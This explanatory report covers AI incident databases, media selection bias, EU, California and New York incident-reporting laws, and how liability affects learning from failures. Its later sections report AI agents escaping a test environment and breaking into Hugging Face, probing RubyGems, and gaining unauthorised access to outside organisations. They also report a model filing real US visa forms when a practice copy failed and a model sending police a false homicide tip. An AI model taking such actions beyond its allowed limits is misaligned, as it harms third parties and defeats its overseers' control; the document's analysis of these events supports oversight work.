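A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a recorded incident and has a similar cause and harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced the category because each full incident takes up an editor's time, while ignoring repeats would hide how often a system fails. Editors can still create separate incidents if combining the events would obscure important differences, such as how each hospital responded. They can also record a coordinated campaign as one incident and an important event within it as another, so a simple count of incidents may include the same harm twice.

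These choices can change which sector looks most dangerous. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, 10 of them in healthcare, and counts the sepsis model as one of those 10. If the editors instead count the model once per hospital, the database has 149 incidents, 59 of them in healthcare, and healthcare's share rises from 10% to about 40%.

Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which the database lists as one incident, though an editor could instead treat the harm to each family as a separate incident. The event also has no clear start, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and no clear end, because many families had children taken into care.

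The open problems that Sidhu and colleagues list include when to count events as one incident or several, and whether to count near misses. They worry more about definitions than about competing sets of labels, because a legal definition can determine who has to report. A database can use more than one set of labels, such as one for causes and another for harms.

The best way to count incidents depends on what the reader needs to know. A hospital choosing software needs to know whether a model has a serious flaw, and one well-documented record can show that. A regulator deciding how urgently to act needs the number of hospitals and patients affected. A database could serve both by keeping one record of each flaw and listing the affected sites under it.

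### What the news leaves out

The five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 all had identifiable victims. Two were each about a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track women. The others were about a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, a knife attack on three children that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and the Australian scribe case.

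A patient whose risk score was too low seldom knows that a score existed, so the patient is unlikely to tell a reporter about the error. If journalists covered one in five fatal crashes involving self-driving cars but only one in 5,000 wrong risk scores in hospitals, 100 crashes and 100,000 wrong scores would each produce 20 stories. A count of those stories would make the two problems look equally common.

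The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), noted that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. They describe two stages of selection, in which journalists favour surprising or controversial events and then only a small fraction of those stories reach the database. Nearly all the stories are in English. The database included 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and 44 involving scams, almost all of which used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

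News stories do report some ordinary malfunctions. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news stories, the largest category was AI that lacked capability or reliability, at 20% of incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18%, and fraud, scams and manipulation 12%. But these percentages cover only incidents that made the news, and nobody knows how many malfunctions went unreported.

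Entry dates can also mislead. One of the two licence-plate cases came from a local news story published in October 2022 but was added to the database nearly four years later. Counting incidents by entry date would put it in the wrong year.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the database with a more complete source. California requires companies to report crashes involving the self-driving cars they test. The researchers divided the life of an AI hazard into six phases, much as epidemiologists do with an outbreak, and inferred the phase from each source separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

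kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa between the two sources was 0.062, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, the sources would have agreed only about 44% of the time. Hospital software gets less press attention than self-driving cars, so the database may be an even poorer guide to trends there. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics missed, which suggests that the records are more useful for close reading than for counting.

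### How much a record explains

A hospital that finds a relevant incident also needs to know why it happened. In their 2022 poster *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak compared three databases and found that they usually recorded the sector and place of a failure but left out important information about its causes, its effects and what anyone did afterwards. They recommended recording changes to a system over time, such as retraining, and letting developers and users report anonymously. Their 2023 paper with the same title became a standard criticism of these databases.

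The main fields in the AI Incident Database identify the product, if known, but still do not include its version or settings. Another clinic could learn from the Australian case that scribes sometimes falsely record drug use, but not necessarily whether its own scribe had the same fault or how the doctor missed the false claim.

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry to capture this kind of detail, but its sources seldom provide it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard worked. The registry also has a field for the level of access an agent had to its tools, which is marked "unknown" in every record.

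Investigators would often need private material to work out why an AI agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into how developers built the agent, the conditions in which it was working, and its own errors of understanding or judgement. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger, for example, it may have been poorly trained, followed instructions hidden in a web page, or misread the request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs and details of how the system works, which companies seldom publish.

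Legal powers to demand records would help, but Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts would still be missing. A hospital may not have kept the log, or somebody may have deleted it. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They recommend recording the uncertainty, as the "known" and "potential" labels do, instead of waiting for proof.

Official investigations can provide much more detail. Richards and colleagues describe how Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital incident reporting, studied the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. He could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because official investigators had published detailed findings. Few AI failures in hospitals or benefits offices get an investigation like that.

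### When companies and agencies respond

Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to fill some of these gaps by tagging reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. They hoped that companies would explain what went wrong and how they would prevent it from happening again.

By March 2025, 163 reports on 48 of the 962 incidents had the tag. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five met the database's definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The organisations promised to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would change. No developer or deployer appeared to have submitted a response to the database itself. Fear of lawsuits is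 one possible reason.

Most of the other tagged reports described reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. In the case of the Michigan sepsis study (Incident 123), an Epic spokesperson told a journalist that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, were more likely than others to have a tagged response. They made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, the editors tagged 21 reports of reactions from parents, police, politicians and others. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because the victims had no one to hold to account.

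Going by the study's percentages, governments had deployed the AI in more than 90 of the 962 incidents, and about a third of those government incidents involved police. Richards and colleagues found only one response among them, Detroit's new limits on face recognition. Detroit accepted those limits to settle a lawsuit, so the database probably did not cause the change.

Tagged responses are an incomplete measure of learning, however, because an agency could fix its software without announcing it, or editors could miss the announcement.

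### Who uses the databases

Researchers use AI incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* mentions one team that reviewed 321 reported incidents to classify AI's privacy risks, and another that used 283 to classify the ways AI systems fail. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings to compare the harms with the risks the companies disclosed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study how to insure AI agents. It concluded that AI use was growing much faster than incidents, but called its own incident index "a very noisy signal".

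Teachers use the AI Incident Database too. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) describes an exercise in a university machine-learning course in which students read ten incident summaries and chose the incident that most grabbed their attention. The paper reports that using the database improved the students' understanding of AI harms and made the harms feel more urgent. The study did not test whether the students later built safer systems.

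The database may also be influencing standards. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used technical guidance, held a workshop on managing AI incidents. McGregor spoke there about common data fields and incident management standards (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). If NIST adopted such fields, hospitals and agencies could use the database's ideas without consulting it directly.

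There is much less evidence about whether courts, hospitals and agencies use the databases. The AI Incident Database's list of current users includes engineers, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public, but not courts, hospitals or agencies. AIAAIC's list, as Rodrigues and colleagues report it, includes lawyers and policymakers. Neither list describes a decision that changed because someone read a record, and the studies by Paeth, Richards and their colleagues examined the databases' contents rather than what readers did after reading them. Some hospitals may consult the databases regularly without saying so.

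The best argument for the databases is that they are free and easy to search. The AI Incident Database's editors tag the product and developer when they know them, which helps readers find studies that leave the product's name out of the title, as Michigan's does. The editors also prefer court filings and official investigations as sources when these are available. A clinic about to buy an AI scribe could spend ten minutes searching for the product and follow the links to better evidence. The databases also keep records of events that the press has stopped covering.

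Outside reports can reveal failures that a company's own monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. A patient may notice a false statement in their medical record that no software would flag.

A hospital officer searching an AI incident database has to look through many reports of deepfakes and car crashes to find a few relevant cases, and those may not explain the cause. Generally, nobody has a duty to read the databases, and an empty search result proves little. If a clinic finds no incidents for an AI scribe, the product may be safe or new, or newspapers may never have reported its errors, so the clinic still has to test it.

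An experiment could test whether the records change anything. Researchers could find clinics that use AI scribes, send a random half of them a one-page summary of the Australian case, and ask all of them six months later how doctors check the notes. The Irish Wikipedia experiment used a similar design. To avoid relying on the clinics' own accounts, the researchers could also plant a few errors in practice notes and count how many the doctors caught.

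## Legal duties to report AI incidents

No company has to report to an AI incident database, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious failures to a government body. These laws cover only certain harms, and as of December 2026, the duty that matters most to hospitals and benefits agencies still has little practical effect.

### Who must report, and how quickly

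The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for certain listed purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits. If a high-risk system causes a "serious incident", its developer must tell the market surveillance authority (a product regulator) of the country where it happened. The developer must report within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the law that harms people across several countries.

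The Act's list of serious incidents resembles the OECD's list of harms, but it counts harm to health, property or the environment only if the harm is serious, and it excludes near misses. The Act's list also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or agency that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital or agency takes over the developer's reporting duties. The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by August 2025, but the draft came out that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

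In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, which left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk (Council of the EU, 2026). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 probably does not require anyone to report anything before then.

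Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its developer later modifies it substantially. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private clinic could therefore use a system released in 2027 for many years without Article 73 applying to it, provided the system is not modified.

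The Act's other reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the law firm Cooley, the obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025.

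California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
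- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm.

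New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the law also set up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
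| EU, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | National regulator, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | Not in practice until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
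| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | DIGIT | 72 hours | No, due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### What happens after a report

Article 73 requires the developer to investigate its own product, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the regulator. The developer must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must notify the Commission whether or not it acts.

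Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to publish the findings of an incident investigation or tell other hospitals that use the same system. Those hospitals would probably hear about a recall, but not about a problem that the developer fixed with a software update. The draft guidance covers the Commission's role in one unfinished line about informing other market authorities through an alert system. Even if the Commission builds that system, the alerts would go to regulators, and hospitals would see them only if the regulators passed them on.

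The 2026 amendments created a separate reporting route for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The developer reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If such a system harmed people in Portugal and its developer's representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish regulator but not the Portuguese one. The AI Office must publish its decision if it finds that a company broke the rules for these systems or makes the company's commitments binding. But there may be no decision to publish if a system harms someone without its developer breaking any rule.

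California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives and may share them with other parts of government. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the reports in anonymised and combined form. A hospital that reads about incidents involving unnamed models cannot tell whether it uses any of those models. New York also plans annual reports.

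### Testing the laws on three ordinary failures

Even if all four duties were already in force, they would not require anyone to report a lawyer's brief containing six cases that a chatbot had made up. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a lawyer's chatbot. If a judge's own research tool invented a case, the tool could be high-risk, but one bad citation would be unlikely to count as a serious incident, because the draft guidance says developers should report rights violations only if they significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". An invented citation is also far below the American thresholds. This gap does little harm, because judges already describe such errors in public rulings.

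The second failure is a missed diagnosis. A prediction model rates a patient with sepsis as low risk, the doctor doesn't look further, and the patient dies. The draft guidance gives almost exactly this case as an example of AI causing harm indirectly. But if the software is a medical device, Article 73 requires the developer to report only rights violations. The death falls under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, much as the FDA's rules might cover it in the United States. Software that is not a medical device is high-risk only if it serves a listed purpose, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, so a sepsis score used on an ordinary ward could fall outside both sets of rules.

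The draft guidance also excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. Because the developer investigates the incident, it has the first chance to argue that the doctor should have noticed the patient's symptoms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not help, because a sepsis model is far too small to qualify and a large chatbot that gives bad medical advice has not escaped its developer's control.

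AI that decides who qualifies for public benefits is on the EU's high-risk list, but wrongful refusals may still go unreported because violations must be large-scale to count as a serious incident. Suppose 100 municipalities use the same model to assess 500 applicants each, and it wrongly refuses 1% of them because of their ethnicity. That makes 500 people in total, but only five in each municipality. An official who notices one or two of the five may reasonably conclude that this is not a serious incident, and then has no duty to tell the developer. The developer is the only party that could add up the cases, and it may never learn of them. A lower threshold for telling the developer than for telling the regulator would solve this.

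The Dutch childcare-benefits model, which used nationality to select people for checks, would probably qualify for a report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS probably would not, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. In all three cases, reporting would also have required the agency to accept that it was violating people's rights, which was the point in dispute.

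### OpenAI's agents and the first reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, because under the law's definition a break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage can qualify only through the clause on deception.

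OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but it had not formally reported an earlier incident in which independent researchers said its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this in September. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require reporting.

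In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

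### Anthropic's disclosure and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

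In July another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for nearly all of that time. A deadline like Article 73's would not have shortened that period, because it starts only when the developer or deployer becomes aware of an incident. Developers need to check what their agents are doing to find such errors sooner.

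The police department and the State Department had not chosen to use these models, so they had no reason to monitor them. No US law appears to have required Anthropic to tell either department.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. These practices are voluntary, and the task force's demand does not have the force of a statute.

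The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can count even if it affects no one outside the company, so the visa applications would probably qualify. An event normally does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also defines near misses, and offers developers a way to report both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It asks developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance is much closer than California's definition to what a hospital safety officer would want, but it does not cover the models most hospitals use to score patients.

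### Independent investigation

In a brief published three weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, GovAI argues that reporting rules should produce knowledge that other developers can use. Investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but the investigations were voluntary and limited in scope, and they left important questions open. GovAI therefore recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

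GovAI's other proposals would make such investigations easier. The rules would cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. They would also specify which data developers must preserve and help trace an agent to whoever runs it. GovAI also suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

In the dispute over Epic's sepsis model, an outside investigator with access to both sides' data could have applied Epic's and Michigan's definitions of sepsis to the same patients. This could have shown how much of the disagreement came from the different definitions, perhaps before Michigan's article came out.

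Such investigations need skilled people and access to private records, so no government could investigate every wrong risk score. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting the burden by separating what every report should contain from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Matias and Zhang argue that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. An investigator would then need records of what the model did, because its own explanation might be false.

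### How much to report, and whether to require it

The Commission's draft guidance defends a narrow threshold on the grounds that a broad one could overwhelm regulators with reports that need no action. Experience with hospital reporting partly supports this worry, since England's old database filled up with reports of falls. But in Pennsylvania, reports of harmless incidents revealed patterns that reports of serious events alone could not. A regulator could ask for full reports of serious harm and only brief, standardised notices of near misses, which software could sort.

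A threshold also determines whose models the rules cover. Matias and Zhang object to rules based on the computing power used in training, because a smaller model can be dangerous if it acts on its own and has access to powerful tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could run a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They would instead base the rules on a system's autonomy, tools and setting.

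Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend beyond developers to others in the supply chain. If a hospital downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see the errors, so they will go unreported under a law that binds only developers. Extending the duty seems right for hospitals and agencies, where a small model in a sensitive job can do more harm than a large one that drafts emails. But a small hospital may struggle with another reporting duty, which is one reason Matias and Zhang also call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

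Mandatory reporting does not guarantee that incidents are reported. Hospitals do not always file the harm reports that state rules require, and outsiders had to reveal the RubyGems incident. Voluntary reporting can work when a company wants to disclose, as Anthropic did, but the company then decides what to disclose and to whom. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which large developers share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety risks, and a hospital would learn nothing from it about a faulty diagnosis tool. Few details about how it works are public.

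A legal duty makes the most sense for deaths and other serious harm, where the temptation to stay silent is strongest. A duty to report near misses is harder to enforce, because often only the people involved know about them, so protecting people who report voluntarily may achieve more than fining those who don't. In either case, the rules should let patients and benefit claimants report too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes users and victims among the people who can supply information, and in the benefits example above, claimants are the most likely to know that something went wrong.

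H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would begin with definitions and voluntary reporting. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes it as an attempt to define terms ranging from hazards and failures to adverse events, and to open a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have working systems, and add other harms later. This order may be politically realistic, since reports of harm can expose companies to lawsuits, but it would leave missed diagnoses and wrongful refusals until last. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

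The EU could help hospitals and agencies more directly with a smaller change to its rules, by requiring developers to send each customer a short notice after a serious incident, listing what failed, in which version and under what settings. Article 73 already requires developers to investigate these incidents and correct the fault, and they generally know who their customers are. With the notice, the people who can switch the system off would not have to wait for a regulator to write a report.

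## Whether liability suppresses or spreads lessons

A developer that tells its customers what failed, in which version and under what settings, also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Many people in medicine and technology believe this risk stops organisations from recording their failures. But lawsuits also reveal facts missing from internal reports, and many hospitals use lawsuits to find errors they had missed.

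### Why a company might not write down a failure

The argument that liability suppresses lessons starts with discovery, the process in a US lawsuit that lets each side demand the other's relevant internal documents. A document showing that a company knew of a fault makes the company more likely to lose and may increase what it has to pay. The people who know most about a fault therefore have a reason to avoid writing about it.

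In June 2026 McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, used this argument to explain why the database still had so few partners. McGregor had expected companies and governments to collect their own records and share them, but eight years after the work began, that network has not formed. The hope for it is reflected in the name of the organisation behind the database, the Responsible AI Collaborative.

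Companies have the engineers and inside knowledge to explain AI failures. But a record of an AI incident documents harm, which an injured person must prove to win damages. Courts have also begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. A bug report might note that an AI scribe added a drug nobody had mentioned, but not that the error reached a patient's medical record. That note could be enough for an engineer to fix the bug, but not for a clinic to judge the danger.

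McGregor believes governments hold back on data about harm for a political reason. Unlike data on security flaws, such data could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to distribute it is still contested.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. In the scribe example, the lawyers might ask for a version that leaves out any drug not mentioned in the recording. That would protect the company's customers, but clinics that use a rival's scribe would learn nothing.

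### When a record pays for itself

Staying silent has a cost too, because a company that doesn't record a fault is less likely to repair it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each injury leads to a $1 million claim. The developer loses 30% of these claims if it has no record of the fault and 60% if it has one. Only a developer with a record repairs the fault, which prevents all later injuries. Its expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

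without a record: 0.3 × (past claims + future claims)

with a record: 0.6 × past claims

With these figures, the record saves the developer money if the repair prevents more claims than have already arisen. If there are two past claims and five future ones, the developer expects to pay $1.2 million with a record and $2.1 million without one. If there are five past claims and two future ones, it expects to pay $3 million with a record and $2.1 million without one. The developer therefore has the strongest financial reason to stay silent when most of the harm has already happened.

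Liability can give an organisation a financial reason to learn from its own failures but discourage it from sharing what it learned. A hospital that warns neighbouring hospitals about a faulty model prevents claims against them, but the warning may strengthen a claim against the hospital that gave it.

### What hospitals learn from being sued

In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Schwartz studied how US hospitals use the claims that patients bring against them. Schwartz sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a national association, mainly risk managers, and received 413 replies (about 8%). The study also included 35 interviews.

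Only 19 respondents reported that their hospitals rarely or never used information from lawsuits to improve safety. Eighty-six percent said their hospitals at least sometimes drew lessons from new claims, 81% from documents and testimony obtained in discovery, and 76% from closed case files.

Hospitals first learned of some errors from these claims. In the survey, 58% of respondents said that more than a tenth of claims contained allegations their hospital had not known about. This was more common in hospitals with over 400 beds (almost 60%) than in those with fewer than 100 (35%), perhaps because staff in a small hospital hear about errors more easily.

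The new allegations mostly concerned treatment errors and missed or late diagnoses. Schwartz cites research at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where almost 25% of malpractice claims alleged errors in diagnosis or treatment, compared with 1.1% of incident reports. One interviewee described a typical case, in which a doctor reads an X-ray as normal and the patient returns three years later with lung cancer. Nobody files an incident report on the day of the X-ray because the error hasn't been discovered. If an AI tool misread the X-ray, a lawsuit could likewise be the hospital's first warning.

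The survey probably overstates how much hospitals learn. People who value lawsuits as a source of information may have been more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers. Lawsuits also reveal only a small part of the harm. In research that Schwartz cites, about 2% of patients injured by negligence brought a claim, while about a third of claims came from people who had not been injured by negligence.

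An insurer can see patterns that a single hospital cannot. Suppose negligent use of an AI tool injures ten patients a year at each of 50 hospitals, and 2% of them sue. Each hospital would receive one claim every five years on average, but an insurer covering all 50 would receive ten a year. RMF Strategies, which belongs to the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, compares claims across hospitals. At the time of Schwartz's study, its data included 30% of US malpractice cases.

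Anaesthesia is the best-known success in learning from malpractice claims. In 1983 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began analysing closed malpractice claims from across the country. About ten years later, the error rate had fallen to one in 200,000 anaesthetics, from one in every 10,000 to 20,000. Many researchers give the analysis most of the credit, but better patient monitors spread in the same period, and there was no comparison group to separate the two effects.

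### What police departments learn

Police departments seem to learn much less. Schwartz's *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, based on documents and interviews, found that officials rarely had much useful information about lawsuits alleging misconduct by their officers. Some departments systematically ignored the lawsuits. In others, technical faults, employee errors and deliberate sabotage undermined attempts to collect data on them.

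Schwartz also asked 140 law enforcement agencies for information about misconduct cases. Marketplace's *Police don't ask* (2015) reports that 18 of the largest cities and counties had no record in any office of what they spent on lawsuits involving the police.

In response to a 2015 report, New York's police department acknowledged that analysing lawsuits had benefits, but it later abandoned its plans to do so, according to the NYC Department of Investigation. The investigators looked at six precincts and found sudden rises and falls in particular types of claim, such as false arrest. These changes could have shown managers where to look for problems, though they don't prove misconduct.

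A few police departments do study lawsuits. Schwartz (2012), in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, found that these departments gathered information at every stage of a case, compared it with other data and used independent auditors. This helped them allow for the weaknesses of lawsuits as evidence, including bias and delays of several years.

It is less clear that studying lawsuits makes the police behave better. *Do Police Learn from Lawsuit Data?* (Johnson, 2012) found that collecting the data was not associated with better deterrence of civil rights cases. But the number of cases is an imperfect measure of misconduct, because it also depends on how willing people are to sue.

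Lawsuits can change what police do. *The Heat is On* (Bird and Shannon, 2024) matched lawsuits against North Carolina police departments with records of traffic stops and found a 16% drop in monthly stops linked to litigation. Officers may have learned to make fewer unjustified stops, or they may have just become more cautious and made fewer stops of every kind.

### Why hospitals and police differ

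Hospitals employ staff to learn from errors and must investigate serious unexpected injuries to keep their accreditation. In 12 of the 25 hospitals in Schwartz's interviews, the same person or department handled both legal risk and patient safety, so what a lawyer discovered could quickly reach someone able to act on it.

In police cases, the city's lawyers may keep information about past misconduct from the police department. Clarke reports in *'Silos' Can Keep Police Departments From Knowledge of Extent of Police Abuse* that they do this deliberately, because they believe a department is easier to sue if it knows about that misconduct.

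Ignorance can protect a city from liability in a way that it does not protect a hospital. A hospital is generally liable for an employee's negligence even if its managers knew nothing about it. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Monell*, a city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the city's own policy or custom, or its deliberate indifference to a known problem, caused the violation. A file of earlier lawsuits could help prove that indifference.

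*Monell's Untapped Potential* (Schwartz, 2025) suggests a way to remove this advantage. Every federal appeals circuit already accepts that a city can be liable because its police failed to investigate citizens' complaints. Schwartz proposes that plaintiffs make the same argument about departments that ignore lawsuits. This approach could also work for AI if courts held that a hospital or agency should have known what a reasonable check of the complaints it received would have revealed.

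These explanations are plausible, but the studies of hospitals and police used different methods and did not test which cause matters most. The studies are also mainly about organisations learning from claims against themselves. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, calls this a "bright side to being sued", but another hospital benefits only if it learns the facts of the case.

### Settlements, sealed files and contracts

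Most settlements are private, and many forbid the injured person to talk. Researchers examined 124 malpractice settlements by the University of Texas's health system and found nondisclosure clauses in 110. All 110 covered the terms of the settlement, 51 also covered the facts of the claim, and 29 barred the patient from reporting to regulators. Restrictions on discussing the facts or reporting to regulators can completely hide a lesson about safety, while keeping the amount secret does little to hide it.

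Courts can also keep evidence private. A protective order lets lawyers see the other side's documents but not share them, and a sealing order closes part of the court's own file. If two families sue over the same AI model in different states, the second may spend months obtaining documents that the first family's lawyers already have. Florida law forbids courts to conceal a public hazard, but a company can still argue that an inaccurate model is not a hazard or that the documents contain trade secrets.

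Some software contracts have prevented hospitals from discussing a product's faults even when nobody has sued. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and later federal rules generally forbid developers of certified health record software to stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. These protections do not cover every AI product, so a hospital buying an uncertified AI scribe should check the contract for a clause restricting such discussion.

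### What companies tell investors

A company's reports to investors could also reveal an AI failure. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) could match 307 of 1,389 events from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in the following year.

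| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation, without a specific account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

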